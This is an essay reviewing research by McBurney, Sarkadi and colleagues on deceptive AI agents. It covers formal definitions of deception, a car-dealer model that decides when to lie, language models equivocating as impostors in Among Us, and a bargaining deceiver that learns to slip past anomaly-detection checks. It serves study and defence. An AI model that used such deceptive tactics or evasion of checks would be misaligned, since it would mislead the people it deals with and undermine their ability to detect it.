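# Peter McBurney on the risks, ethics and legitimate uses of deceptive AI agents

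## McBurney's work on deception and what he means by the word

Peter McBurney is a professor of computer science at King's College London and a former head of its Department of Informatics. His university profile lists his research interests as argumentation, autonomous agents, agent communication, cyber-security and decision theory. Since 2018 he has also published a small body of work on machines that deceive, nearly all of it co-written.

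In this field, an agent is a program that acts on its own towards goals, often on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. A shopper, for example, might send an agent to haggle over a car with a seller, who may well have an agent too. Several agents that exchange messages or act in a shared setting form a multi-agent system. Agents with different principals cannot give each other orders, so they have to persuade. McBurney has spent much of his career on the rules for doing so, which set out who may make a claim, who may challenge it and what counts as an answer. In 2003 he, Rogier van Eijk, Simon Parsons and Leila Amgoud published a protocol for agents that negotiate purchases. Later papers dealt with how an agent can model its opponent in a debate and reason about whom to trust.

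Deception is a natural next topic for someone with that background, since an agent that argues has to rely on what other agents tell it. Two further ideas from the field let a programmer represent deception. The first is the BDI agent, which is programmed with explicit beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (what it would like to be the case) and intentions (what it has committed itself to doing). The second is theory of mind, which is an agent's model of what another agent believes, wants and intends. Using both, a programmer can write a line that amounts to "the seller believes that the buyer believes the car is safe".

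### Who signed what

McBurney's own list, *Publications of Peter McBurney*, has six papers from 2018 to 2021 on deception or theory of mind. He is not the first author of any of them. Ştefan Sarkadi, who moved from King's to the French institute Inria, is the first author of four, and Alison Panisson, a computer scientist in Brazil, is the first author of the other two. Parsons co-authored all six.

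Three of the papers contain most of the argument. *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson, Sarkadi, McBurney, Parsons and Rafael Bordini, 2018) sets out the vocabulary. It appeared in the CEUR-WS proceedings of a workshop on trust held in Stockholm. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) models one deceiver and one questioner. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) simulates how deceivers affect a population that shares knowledge. Sarkadi's two-page *Deception* (2018) is often grouped with these papers but should be treated separately, since he wrote it alone.

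McBurney also helped start a workshop series. On 13 January 2020 Sarkadi circulated the *Call for Papers 1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI at ECAI20*, which listed the organisers as himself, McBurney, Liz Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and MIT. The workshop, DeceptECAI, was planned for June in Santiago de Compostela but took place online at the end of August because of the pandemic. In the call, the organisers first admitted that no theory of deception dominates the field, then invited computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and military scholars to discuss the "threats, risks, and even benefits" of designing deceptive AI.

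That "even" fits the rest of the call, where most of the questions are about understanding and containing deception: which machine behaviour should count as deceptive, what reasoning lies behind it, how society can reduce the harm, and how engineers can build agents so that people know when and why they deceive. But the organisers also asked why anyone should, or shouldn't, build or model deceptive machines, and they didn't offer an answer. The call shows only that McBurney considered this question open in 2020.

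Peta Masters, Sarkadi and Ben Wright organised a second workshop, DeceptAI, in August 2021. McBurney was not an organiser, but he co-edited the joint proceedings, *Deceptive AI* (Sarkadi, Wright and colleagues, 2021). The book collects 12 papers chosen from 16 submissions across the two meetings, which gives some idea of how small the field was. The views in the papers belong to their authors, not the editors.

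That leaves the blog Vukutu as the one place where McBurney may be speaking for himself about these matters. Its posts are signed only "peter", but they cover McBurney's main interests: argumentation between machines, blockchains and the logic of dialogue. This is good evidence that he wrote them, but not proof.

### Lies, bullshit and deception

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshitting, and Martin Caminada brought the distinction into computer science in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*. A liar says the opposite of what he believes to be true, while a bullshitter makes a statement without having a view on whether it is true. Panisson and colleagues adopted both concepts and added deception, using a car sale as their setting.

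Suppose a dealer believes that a car's brakes are faulty and says to a buyer, "The brakes are sound." That is a lie: the speaker believes the statement to be false. Now suppose the dealer has never looked at the brakes and says the same words. That is bullshit, a statement made without any belief about whether it is true. Nothing in the sentence distinguishes the two cases, and nor does the state of the brakes. If they turn out to be fine, the first dealer has still lied. (Sarkadi's solo paper gives a looser account, on which lying is saying that something is true when in fact it is false. An honest mistake would then be a lie, so the version based on the speaker's belief is the better one.)

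Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker is trying to make the listener believe. For example, a car dealer might tell a buyer, "This car is safe," knowing the buyer will conclude that it is worth buying. If the dealer wants the buyer to reach that conclusion but thinks it is false, the dealer is deceiving the buyer, whether or not the statement is also a lie.

In the 2019 paper, Sarkadi and colleagues formalised this. They define deception as the intention of a deceiver, Donald, to make a questioner, Ivan, believe something that Donald believes is false, in order to achieve some further goal. Because deception is an intention, a failed attempt still counts, and they define success separately. Falsehood is judged by Donald's beliefs and not by the facts, so if Donald is wrong he can "successfully" deceive Ivan into believing something true. The definition also requires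 Donald to hold a belief on the matter, so it excludes a dealer who has no idea whether a car is worth buying but talks the buyer into it anyway.

### Misleading with the truth

Someone can deceive by saying only true things, both in everyday usage and under the 2019 definition, which does not depend on whether the statements are true.

Donald says ψ to get Ivan to conclude φ. Ivan accepts the rule "if ψ then φ", and Donald knows that he does. Donald believes φ is false. In the paper's standard set-up Donald accepts the same rule, so it follows from his beliefs that ψ is false too, and he can only get Ivan to conclude φ by lying about ψ. The paper also covers the case where Donald believes ψ, in which he can tell the truth and still deceive Ivan. It leaves out a further condition, which is that Donald can no longer accept Ivan's rule himself, or his beliefs would contradict each other. A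 truthful deceiver has to know of an exception that the target doesn't know about. For example, a car dealer says, correctly, "The last owner had it serviced every year," and the buyer infers that the car is sound, but the dealer knows about the crash last month.

Sarkadi's solo paper describes a second way to do this. If the listener thinks the speaker is a liar, the speaker can tell the truth and count on the listener to believe the opposite. In both cases, checking each statement against the facts would turn up nothing false.

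### Misleading without a plan

It is harder to say whether a system deceives when it leaves people with false beliefs but nobody can point to an intention in it. The 2019 paper requires a deceiver to have a theory of the target's mind, arguing that without one the deceiver could not have worked out what the target would infer. If Ivan ends up believing something false because of an action Donald took at random, that "cannot be called deception".

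This works well for a BDI agent, whose beliefs and goals anyone can read in its program, but less well for agents that learn. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) point to a negotiation program that Mike Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017 by having it bargain against itself. It learnt to deceive without any human designing it to. It would show interest in an item that was worthless to it, then give the item up as though making a concession. No programmer wrote down a belief about the other side or a wish to mislead it. To apply the 2019 definition, we would need to know whether the trained network contained anything that could properly be called a belief or a wish, and the definition gives no way to find out.

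Sarkadi and colleagues, including McBurney, made a sharper distinction in their 2021 paper. Near the end, they describe the bots then spreading fake news as "merely tools in the hands of human agents", without deceptive intent. They also set aside artificial agents that learn a deceptive policy and "mindlessly apply it", a category that seems to include the negotiation program. They worried instead about a future agent that forms its own goals and intentions and can out-think people in public debate.

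This view has some merit, because if a bot is a tool, then the deceiver is whoever runs it, and blame goes to a person who can answer for it. But the same paper does not always use the word so strictly. It opens by treating deception as a strategic behaviour that agents use to gain an advantage, and describes deceptive behaviour arising even among "simplistic artificial agents" on social media. The deceivers in its simulation have no theory of mind, so they would not count as deceivers by the 2019 test. They are players following a fixed strategy, which others copy when it succeeds.

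The 2019 program has a similar gap. The rule that makes Donald give a deceptive answer checks what Ivan would infer and how likely the trick is to work, but not what Donald himself believes. The same rule would fire if Donald were honestly persuading Ivan of something true, so the label "deception" depends on the beliefs the authors gave Donald in the example.

### Does deception need an intention?

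In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) keep intention as a condition of deception, but they define both belief and intention by what an agent does and would do, so that nobody has to credit an AI system with a theory of mind. Some accounts of the dispute are therefore only partly right to say that they judge deception by behaviour instead of intention.

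On their account, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. It intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so it would have chosen differently if the effect was going to happen anyway. One agent deceives another about a proposition when it intends to bring about the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe the proposition.

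Their main example is a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It gains 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. Its opponent gains 1 point for attacking a weak army or not attacking a strong one. In one equilibrium, the army always defends, and the opponent attacks only an army that retreats. A weak army does better by bluffing, which earns it 2 points, than by honestly retreating, which would bring an attack and earn it only 1. The opponent also does better by not attacking an army that defends, because nine in ten of those armies are strong.

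When the army is weak, defending counts as deception under this definition. The opponent acts as though it knew the army was strong, and it would have attacked had it known the army was weak. The weak army would have retreated if the opponent had never been going to attack, so it defended in order to prevent the attack. The definition also rightly excludes unintentional errors, such as when a submarine sends an honest message that is garbled by noise or a tennis umpire makes a bad call in good faith.

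Oddly, under this definition, even a strong army that knows it is strong does not count as believing it, because the army defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour never depends on its strength. This doesn't affect the verdict, since a strong army isn't misleading anyone, but it shows how much "belief" here differs from the ordinary word. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify either beliefs or intentions.

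Sarkadi had already argued in his solo paper that studying inputs and outputs will most likely reveal nothing about hidden intentions. For example, someone who hates tea but wants a friend to think otherwise might drink it in front of the friend every day. The friend sees only the tea-drinking and reasonably, but wrongly, concludes that the person likes tea.

This objection is sound against merely watching behaviour, but it is weaker against the test that Ward and colleagues propose, which is to consider what the tea-drinker would do if the friend were away or already convinced. Researchers can rarely find this out about a person, but they can often rerun a program in the same situation with one thing changed. The behavioural definition is therefore considerably more usable for machines than the tea story suggests.

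The blog Vukutu, if it is McBurney's, complicates his position further. Its post *The epistemology of intelligence*, which is about spies rather than machines, holds that "there is no fact of the matter with intentions" and favours asking how a person tends to act and what would change that. This view is much closer to that of Ward and colleagues than to the papers McBurney co-wrote, which treat intentions as things an agent has and a modeller can write down.

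The definitions differ most clearly when a speaker has no view of the truth, like the dealer who never checked the car but calls it safe to get the sale. If the car is unsafe and the buyer believes him, Ward and colleagues can count this as deception, since they require only that the deceiver not believe the claim. The 2019 definition excludes it because the dealer doesn't believe the claim is false. This difference matters for language models. Another post, *AI Hallucinations*, on Vukutu, says that such models cannot distinguish their true outputs from their invented ones. If so, their falsehoods would be bullshit in the 2018 sense and fall outside the 2019 definition.

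In more recent experiments, researchers had language models play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to escape detection by the rest of the crew. The games produced more than a million tokens of discussion. The impostors misled others mainly by equivocating and seldom lied outright. They misled more under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win. They spoke much like the honest players, though they explained and denied somewhat more.

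These players act on their own through a whole game, unlike the bots of 2021, which people used to produce and spread fake news. But the rules of the game give the impostor its reason to mislead, so the results show what a model does with such a goal, not whether it would form one itself, which the 2021 paper treated as still to come. On Ward and colleagues' account, the evidence is suggestive, because what the models say changes with their role and the pressure on them. To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to replay an impostor's turn with the vote already decided and see whether the impostor still equivocates. The 2019 definition also requires that the model believes the crew's conclusion is false and has worked out what the crew will infer, neither of which a transcript of the discussion can establish.

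## Why model deceptive agents in order to defend against them

The 2019 paper by Sarkadi and colleagues, of whom McBurney is the fourth of six, describes a program that deceives, so its authors had to explain why anyone should write one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines may one day have both reasons to deceive and the ability to do it.
2. Such machines would damage trust between people and AI.
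3. Detecting their deception requires a model of how they deceive.
4. So researchers should build such models.

The authors call the prospect of machines that understand other minds and have reasons to deceive them "dark from an ethical perspective". They also give a reason for modelling deception that is unrelated to defence, which is that a complete theory of communication has to cover it. The first two steps of the argument about defence are fairly easy to accept, but it depends mostly on the third, which the authors qualify with "arguably".

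### How the deceiver chooses an answer

In the model, Ivan, the questioner, knows he is missing some information, so he asks Donald, the deceiver, about it. Ivan has no view yet on the conclusion Donald wants him to reach. This assumption keeps the model simple but leaves out targets who already have an opinion.

Donald can answer yes or no. For each answer, he adds it to what he thinks Ivan already believes and works out what Ivan would conclude. If one of the answers leads to the conclusion he wants, he estimates the chance that it will work:

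estimated success = trust × communicative skill × confidence in his theory of mind

Trust, communicative skill and confidence are each a number between 0 and 1. Trust is how much Ivan trusts what Donald tells him, communicative skill is how well Donald can read that trust, and confidence is how sure Donald is about what Ivan believes. Trust and skill come from interpersonal deception theory, a psychological account of how social factors affect people's success at deceiving and at spotting deception. Confidence is the paper's own addition.

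Donald then attempts deception if the estimate reaches his threshold, which is 0.25 if he is reckless and 0.75 if he is cautious. Otherwise he gives an answer that doesn't lead Ivan to the false conclusion. In the standard set-up, that answer is the truth. Ivan believes the answer if his trust reaches his own threshold, which is 0.25 if he is credulous and 0.75 if he is sceptical. Otherwise he believes the opposite of what Donald said.

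### Selling an unsafe car

In the paper's example, Donald is a car dealer and Ivan is thinking of buying a BMW. Both accept that a safe car is worth buying. Donald believes the BMW is unsafe and not worth buying, but he wants Ivan to buy it. Ivan asks whether it is safe.

Suppose trust, skill and confidence are all 0.8. Donald works out that "yes" would lead Ivan to buy and "no" would not. His estimate for "yes" is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so he lies if he is reckless but tells the truth if he is cautious. Ivan is sceptical, but his trust of 0.8 is above his threshold of 0.75, so he believes the reckless Donald's lie and decides to buy.

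The authors also run the model with trust at 0.4 and the other two values kept at 0.8. The estimate drops to 0.256, well short of what a cautious Donald requires, so he truthfully says that the car is not safe. The sceptical Ivan takes this for a lie and concludes that the car is safe and that he should buy it, which is the result Donald wanted but was not trying to bring about. The authors call this "unintended deception" and consider it their most significant result.

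The outcome depends on both characters. The table below gives all four pairings for the same values. A reckless dealer lies because 0.256 is just over 0.25.

| Dealer | Buyer | Dealer's answer | Buyer's belief | Is the buyer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Sceptical | Not safe (true) | Safe | No |
| Cautious | Credulous | Not safe (true) | Not safe | Yes |
| Reckless | Sceptical | Safe (a lie) | Not safe | Yes |
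| Reckless | Credulous | Safe (a lie) | Safe | No |

The authors conclude that sceptical attitudes can harm the people who hold them, and that sceptics may even reward deceivers, who get what they want without incurring whatever penalty a lie would carry. This counts only against blanket scepticism, since in the third row scepticism works exactly as a buyer would hope.

The sceptic does even worse against a cautious dealer than the authors suggest. Donald gets his estimate by multiplying Ivan's trust by two numbers that are at most 1, so the estimate can never be higher than that trust. A cautious dealer therefore lies only when trust is at least 0.75, which is also when a sceptical buyer believes him. Whenever trust is lower, the dealer tells the truth and the buyer rejects it. So the sceptic believes every lie a cautious dealer tells, and is wrong every time he disbelieves the dealer.

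### Is unintended deception deception?

By the paper's own definition, this case is not deception, because deception requires an intention to mislead and Donald has given up the attempt. He still wants Ivan to buy the car, but a BDI agent's desires are separate from its intentions. Confusingly, the case does meet the paper's separate definition of *successful* deception, which requires only that Ivan reach a conclusion that Donald believes is false and wants him to reach. The case therefore counts as successful deception without counting as deception. It would be more accurate to say that Ivan deceived himself, and the paper comes close to this when it describes sceptics as prone to self-deception.

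The label affects who gets the blame. In a chapter he wrote alone for the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), Sarkadi argues that models should represent unintended deception so that we can tell whether to hold an agent responsible. The cautious dealer seems blameless, at least for this sale, because he answered truthfully and did not expect Ivan to disbelieve him, unlike the speaker described earlier who tells the truth in order to be disbelieved.

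The 2019 model cannot represent a deceiver who deliberately exploits scepticism. When Donald simulates Ivan's reaction, he always assumes that Ivan will believe the answer. He takes trust into account only afterwards, when he estimates the deception's success. According to the paper, a deceiver who exploited scepticism would need a more elaborate theory of mind than Donald has.

### What the result depends on

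Unintended deception happens only because Ivan believes the opposite of what he distrusts. If he could suspend judgement, he would hear "not safe", give it no weight, and still not know whether to buy the car, but he would not have a false belief. The model rules this out by giving Ivan the goal of no longer being ignorant, so he always has to settle on an answer. His threshold is even stranger. If trust is the probability that the answer is true, a sceptic with trust of 0.74 thinks that Donald is probably telling the truth, yet concludes that he is lying.

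Ivan also ignores Donald's motives. A dealer who calls his own car unsafe is speaking against his interest, and most buyers would believe him for that reason, even if they didn't generally trust him. Ivan can't reason like this because all he knows about Donald's mind is that Donald has the answer. Ivan's mistake arguably supports the case for modelling deception better than the authors' conclusion does. He makes it because he has no idea how or why a dealer would deceive him, and even a crude idea would have prevented it.

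The numbers are weaker. Sarkadi and colleagues don't say how to work out trust, skill or confidence, because they say this would change the paper's focus. They describe the estimate as a conditional probability but calculate it by multiplying the three values, which is correct only if the three are independent. They may well not be, since a dealer who knows a customer well is likely to be both good at reading her trust and sure of what she believes. If we treat the values as the chances of three things that all have to go right, with each at 0.8, the overall chance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on how the three are related. At 0.8, a cautious dealer would lie too. The finding about cautious dealers and sceptics still holds, because the overall chance can't exceed trust.

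The model was not tested on people either. The paper presents it as a way to analyse deceptive machines independently of user studies, in contrast to Clark's earlier "lying machine", whose fallacious arguments psychologists had tested on human audiences. This is reasonable if the aim is to see what follows from a set of assumptions, but it leaves open whether anyone behaves like Ivan. Truth-default theory, which Sarkadi (2024) draws on in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, gives some reason to doubt it. The theory holds that people believe what others tell them until something in the context makes them suspicious, so a listener who starts from distrust and reverses whatever she hears would be unusual.

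### Does detection need a model of deception?

The 2019 model does not detect deception. Ivan's scepticism is a fixed attitude, and Sarkadi's chapter for Castagna and colleagues distinguishes a tendency to disbelieve from an ability to detect. The chapter compares three models he co-authored and marks only one as representing detection. That model, which was not implemented, comes from a paper on storytelling he wrote with McBurney and Parsons, in which a deceiver tries to build a story that an interrogator will have to accept. The 2019 paper leaves detection to future work, so it can't show that a model of deception makes detection possible.

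Research on people offers some support. Sarkadi reports that looking for outward signs of lying, such as fleeting facial expressions, detects lies only slightly better than chance. He adds that interrogators do better when they have trained in counter-deception. For example, they might pretend to already know something so that the suspect's answers confirm or reveal it. This suggests that understanding how a liar thinks is helpful, though not that it is necessary.

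*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), which Sarkadi co-authored, provides a fairly direct counterexample. Its agents can notice that someone is deceiving them "even if they cannot understand how".

They used a twelve-round bargaining game in which a sender offers a receiver a share of some money each round. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing for that round. The receiver expects the sender either to make offers at random or to bargain selfishly. Rejecting a low offer from a selfish sender is worthwhile because that sender will then offer more. Rejecting a random sender's offer doesn't raise later offers, so the best policy with that sender is to accept every offer.

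A more sophisticated sender can exploit this. It opens with a more generous offer than any bargainer would make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is acting at random and accepts the low offers that follow. In the simulations, this let the sender keep 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected. The receiver could not detect the deception because its theory of mind did not include senders that model the receiver.

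Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver two checks. The first tests whether the offers look like those of a known type of sender. The program compresses the sequence of offers, since an overly repetitive sequence compresses better than a random one should. The second tests whether the receiver has earned about as much as it should have so far. If no known type of sender passes both checks, the receiver stops cooperating for the rest of the game, which deprives the deceiver of its profits. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

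The defence has drawbacks. With strict settings, the receiver also punished senders that really were random. Against one of the deceivers, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. Because the deceiver had information about how the checks worked, it learned to vary its offers just enough to pass them for longer.

Step three of the argument is therefore too strong. The receiver needed only a model of ordinary behaviour to notice that something was wrong. But the researchers did need a model of deception, because they had to build a deceiver to test their defence and find out how an opponent would get round it. This kind of alarm also can't distinguish a deceiver from an honest stranger who behaves unexpectedly, so knowing how deception works still helps if the aim is to decide who is to blame as well as to limit the damage.

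### The same knowledge helps deceivers

A model of how to deceive can also serve as instructions. Sarkadi and colleagues put their program online, and they don't discuss in the paper who else might use it.

Sarkadi, writing alone in 2024, comes closest to a reply. He wrote that modelling theory of mind has "both risks and benefits", since it could help agents align their values with those of humans but could also let machines outdo humans at deception. He also warns that waiting is risky, because designers may build fully autonomous deceivers before we are able to explain them, and he wants such models to inform regulation. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't settle how much of it to publish.

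A later simulation, *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), makes the worry hard to dismiss. In a population of deceivers and investigators, the investigators had to reason one level deeper than the deceivers to dominate them, where each level adds a layer of reasoning about what the other side thinks. Deceivers can add levels too, so an advance in theory of mind does not favour the defence for long.

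The danger seems small for the 2019 model. Much of the difficulty in deceiving someone is judging how much they trust you and what they already believe, and the model takes both as given. This makes it of little use to a fraudster and also limits its use to an investigator. The objection would be more serious for a program that could infer trust and beliefs from a conversation. Keeping hand-built models secret also would not stop language models from misleading people, since they don't need such a model to do it.

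### What language models do

Milkowski and Weninger ran the Among Us games described earlier for *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They had copies of Llama 3.2, a Meta language model from 2024, play a text version of the game in groups of four to eight. They ran each of eleven combinations of crew size and number of impostors 100 times. The crew win by finishing their tasks or by voting out every impostor, and the impostors win by killing crew members until the sides are equal in number. When a player finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The researchers told each player its role and objectives but did not script what it said.

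They then had another language model, Google's Gemini, sort the players' statements into three forms of deception from interpersonal deception theory, which Sarkadi and colleagues had also used. Of the statements Gemini classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, such as a player saying that it was near a room but didn't really see what happened. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods and 0.7% were concealment, while the remaining 6% or so were missing or impossible to classify. The researchers used the number of ejections in a game as a measure of social pressure, and it had a correlation of about 0.57 with equivocation.

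These percentages need some caution. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, compared with 73% agreement between the two humans, but agreement about a label doesn't show that the label is right. In the paper's breakdown by role, equivocation also dominates among the crew, who had no crime to hide, so the category probably includes much honest uncertainty. The figure for concealment looks too low, because an impostor who sits through a meeting without mentioning a killing is concealing it the whole time. The link with ejections may also partly reflect that games with more ejections tend to have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind. Results from a single 2024 model are also weak evidence about the much stronger models in use by late 2026.

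Even so, the results expose a gap in the 2019 model. Donald can only say yes or no, so when a lie looks too risky he has to tell the truth. The language models seem to have favored something in between. It would be easy enough to let Donald also give a vague answer, which is less likely to convince Ivan but also less likely to get Donald caught. He might then lie to people who trusted him and hedge with people who didn't, which would fit the rise in equivocation as suspicion grew.

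But a good fit would not show that a language model reasons like Donald. Milkowski and Weninger suggest a simpler explanation. Developers train these models to avoid falsehoods while sounding plausible and helpful, and vagueness satisfies both demands without any intention to mislead. An experimenter could test the two explanations by telling an impostor how much the other players trust it. If it lied more when trust was high, that would be some evidence for a calculation like Donald's. If the level of trust made no difference, the 2019 formula would be a poor description of what the model was doing. For now, hand-built models of belief are more useful for suggesting such experiments than for explaining why a language model misled someone.

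Models of deceptive agents may become more useful if engineers build them into the agents. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), which Sarkadi co-wrote, proposes combining language models with explicit records of what each party believes and intends. The language model would suggest interpretations of a conversation, and the record would keep the evidence for them and how uncertain they were. People could then check the record for inconsistencies. This would address a weakness that Mirsky and colleagues see in current models, which can give a plausible account of someone's intentions but fail to keep to it or revise it properly when new evidence arrives. However, the record would only help to expose deception if the agent relied on it when deciding what to say, and an agent could keep a consistent record of its beliefs while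 acting on something else.

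## The harm deception does to shared knowledge, and how to limit it

*The evolution of deception* (2021) moves from a single deceiver and target to a population in which some members only pretend to contribute to shared knowledge. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that deceivers can destroy cooperation even where other members punish open free-riding, and that machines may learn to deceive from the agents they deal with. As a remedy, they propose that members investigate each other. Sarkadi and Alex Rutherford developed the model, and McBurney, Parsons and Rahwan supervised.

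### A game about sharing

The simulation uses a public goods game, in which players may pay into a pool that the game multiplies and divides equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. The pool stands for shared knowledge. A contributor shares something true, an open free-rider uses the knowledge but shares nothing, and a deceiver passes off something false as a contribution.

Five players take part at a time. Each can contribute 1 to a pool, which is tripled and split equally among all five. If everyone contributes, each player receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If one player holds back, everyone receives 2.4, so the four contributors gain 1.4 each and the free-rider gains 2.4. The group does best when everyone contributes, but each player gains 0.4 by holding back, because a contribution of 1 returns only 0.6 to the person who made it. Players can also sit out for a fixed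 0.3, which is better than playing when hardly anyone contributes.

All 100 agents in the population start as open free-riders. They compare payoffs and tend to switch to strategies that had higher payoffs, but occasionally an agent switches at random. The stronger the imitation, the more reliably an agent picks the higher-payoff strategy. Each version of the game ran 1,000 times at each of two imitation strengths, with 100,000 rounds per run. The results are the average share of agents following each strategy.

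### What it costs to deceive

A deceiver saves the contribution and escapes the punishment for open free-riding, but has to keep up the pretence. The cost of this has two parts, which the authors add together:

mental effort = agents to deceive × share of open free-riders × (1 − skill)

risk of leaking evidence = interrogators × (1 − skill) × penalty

Interrogators are players who give up some of their own payoff to find and punish deceivers. The first formula includes the share of open free-riders on the assumption that people trust each other less when they see a lot of free-riding, so deceiving them takes more effort.

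Suppose 20 of the 100 agents are open free-riders, 10 are sitting out, and a deceiver has to fool the other 70, including 10 interrogators. With skill at 0.5 and the penalty at 0.8, the effort is 70 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 7 and the leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4, for a total of 11. Each other agent has a 4 in 99 chance of being in the deceiver's group of five, so the model scales the total down to about 0.44, which is less than half of what an agent gives up by contributing honestly.

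### Six versions of the game

Some contributors also police the others. Individual punishers pay 0.7 for each open free-rider they punish. Members of a punishment pool pay a flat 0.7 in advance, whether or not anyone free-rides. Neither group can punish deceivers, since only interrogators catch them. Contributors who do no policing pay a small tax to support those who do.

In the table, contributors include everyone who pays in, free-riders include deceivers, and the remaining agents sat out.

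| Version of the game | Contributors, weaker imitation | Contributors, strong imitation | Free-riders, strong imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deceivers; individual and pool punishers | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Deceivers added, same punishers | 19.3% | 19.5% | 61.8% |
| Deceivers, pool punishers and separate interrogators | 18.7% | 18.7% | 59.4% |
| Deceivers, individual punishers and separate interrogators | 20.2% | 20.3% | 59.9% |
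| Deceivers, and pool punishers who also interrogate | 13.9% | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| Deceivers, and individual punishers who also interrogate | 27.8% | 77.0% | 15.9% |

Adding deceivers also brings back open free-riders, who go from almost none to 32% of the population, slightly more than the deceivers themselves. This is probably because deceivers earn more than the players who pay for punishment, so the punishers dwindle and free-riding openly becomes safe again.

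Interrogators make little difference when others punish open free-riders. When a central pool both interrogates and punishes open free-riders, fewer players contribute than with no interrogators. Cooperation recovers only when individual players do both jobs and imitation is strong, and even then results vary widely between runs.

In this model, cooperation lasts when almost everybody polices everybody else. The 77% who cooperate are mostly investigators (74% of the population), with few plain contributors (about 3%). Similarly, nearly everyone in the game without deceivers is an individual punisher.

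### How much the formulas decide

The first game to include deceivers is designed so that nobody can catch them. When there are no open free-riders, deceiving also takes no mental effort, so the first deceiver among honest players saves a contribution of 1 at no disadvantage. Cooperation was therefore bound to break down. The result illustrates that punishing visible free-riding won't protect people from hidden free-riding, but it is not independent evidence that deception causes cooperation to break down in real societies.

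The advantage of decentralised policing also comes largely from the costs assumed in the model. For a lone deceiver of skill 0.5 among 99 investigators, the paper's formulas give deceiving a cost of 1.6. Investigating individually costs about 1.03, nearly all of it the contribution, so deceiving is the worse choice. Investigating through the central pool adds a flat 0.7, for a total of about 1.76, so deceiving is the better choice even when everyone else is an investigator. The 0.7 comes from earlier work on corruption, and some central bodies may well have high standing costs. But a central fact-checker can also check a claim once on everyone's behalf, and the model doesn't include that benefit.

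The recovery to 77% looks fragile for another reason. Suppose one plain contributor appears among 99 individual investigators. The contributor loses 0.5 to a tax, while each investigator loses 0.5 by questioning the contributor but receives a small share of the tax. After scaling, each investigator's payoff is 0.0002 higher than the contributor's. If a second plain contributor appears, the investigators have twice as many contributors to question and do worse than them. Under the strongest imitation, agents always adopt the better strategy, however small the difference, so a lone contributor soon goes back to investigating. Under weaker imitation, so small a gap has little effect, so plain contributors can build up, investigators decline and deceivers return.

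This probably explains why the two imitation settings give 28% and 77% in this version but almost identical results in the other five. If so, the paper's best result depends on setting both the tax and the cost of questioning someone at 0.5. Sarkadi and colleagues report that a higher tax helps the investigators in this version, which is consistent with this explanation.

They also find that deception wins out as skill approaches 1, even against individual investigators. This follows directly from the formulas, which multiply both parts of the deceiver's cost by (1 − skill). But the deterrent fails at a much lower skill than that. For a lone deceiver among 99 investigators, the cost is 3.2 × (1 − skill), which drops below the cost of contributing honestly at a skill of about 0.7. A heavier penalty would help up to a point, but it would not deter a deceiver who is never caught.

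*Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) reports an earlier simulation that supports the emphasis on cost. Agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Even a very small and temporary group of deceivers could push the population towards constant betrayal, and whether deceivers survived depended heavily on the cost of deceiving. Neither study measured that cost in the real world. The 2021 paper suggests calibrating its model against data on how often people lie, which would be a good first step.

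### From the game to real institutions

Sarkadi and colleagues apply their results to the internet. They borrow the "tragedy of the digital commons" from Greco and Floridi, who applied the tragedy of the commons to information in 2004. Just as herders can ruin a shared pasture by each grazing too many animals, people can ruin shared knowledge by exploiting it and polluting it with falsehoods. Sarkadi and colleagues recommend systems in which members check each other's claims and demote bad sources case by case, rather than centralised regulation of public knowledge, which they associate with Facebook and Instagram.

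This is an analogy, since nothing in the game represents a platform, a moderator or a news story. Sarkadi and colleagues partly admit this when they say that the challenge is to find real mechanisms that could play the investigators' part. They add in a footnote that one might have hoped the media would play it, but that the media has "largely failed in its duty".

Their main real-world example is Silk Road, an online drug market whose users reviewed sellers on its forums and earned rewards for exposing bad ones. *Traveling the Silk Road* (2012) analysed 184,804 pieces of feedback from the site and found that 97.8% were positive. This is limited evidence for decentralised checking, because buyers' ratings on eBay were even more positive, so high marks may mostly show that people rate generously. Silk Road also ran an escrow system, which holds a buyer's money until the sale is complete, and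 its operators could oversee these sales. According to the study, most scams probably took place outside escrow, where there was neither feedback nor oversight. Silk Road therefore combined user reviews with central control, and the central control may have been much of what kept sellers honest.

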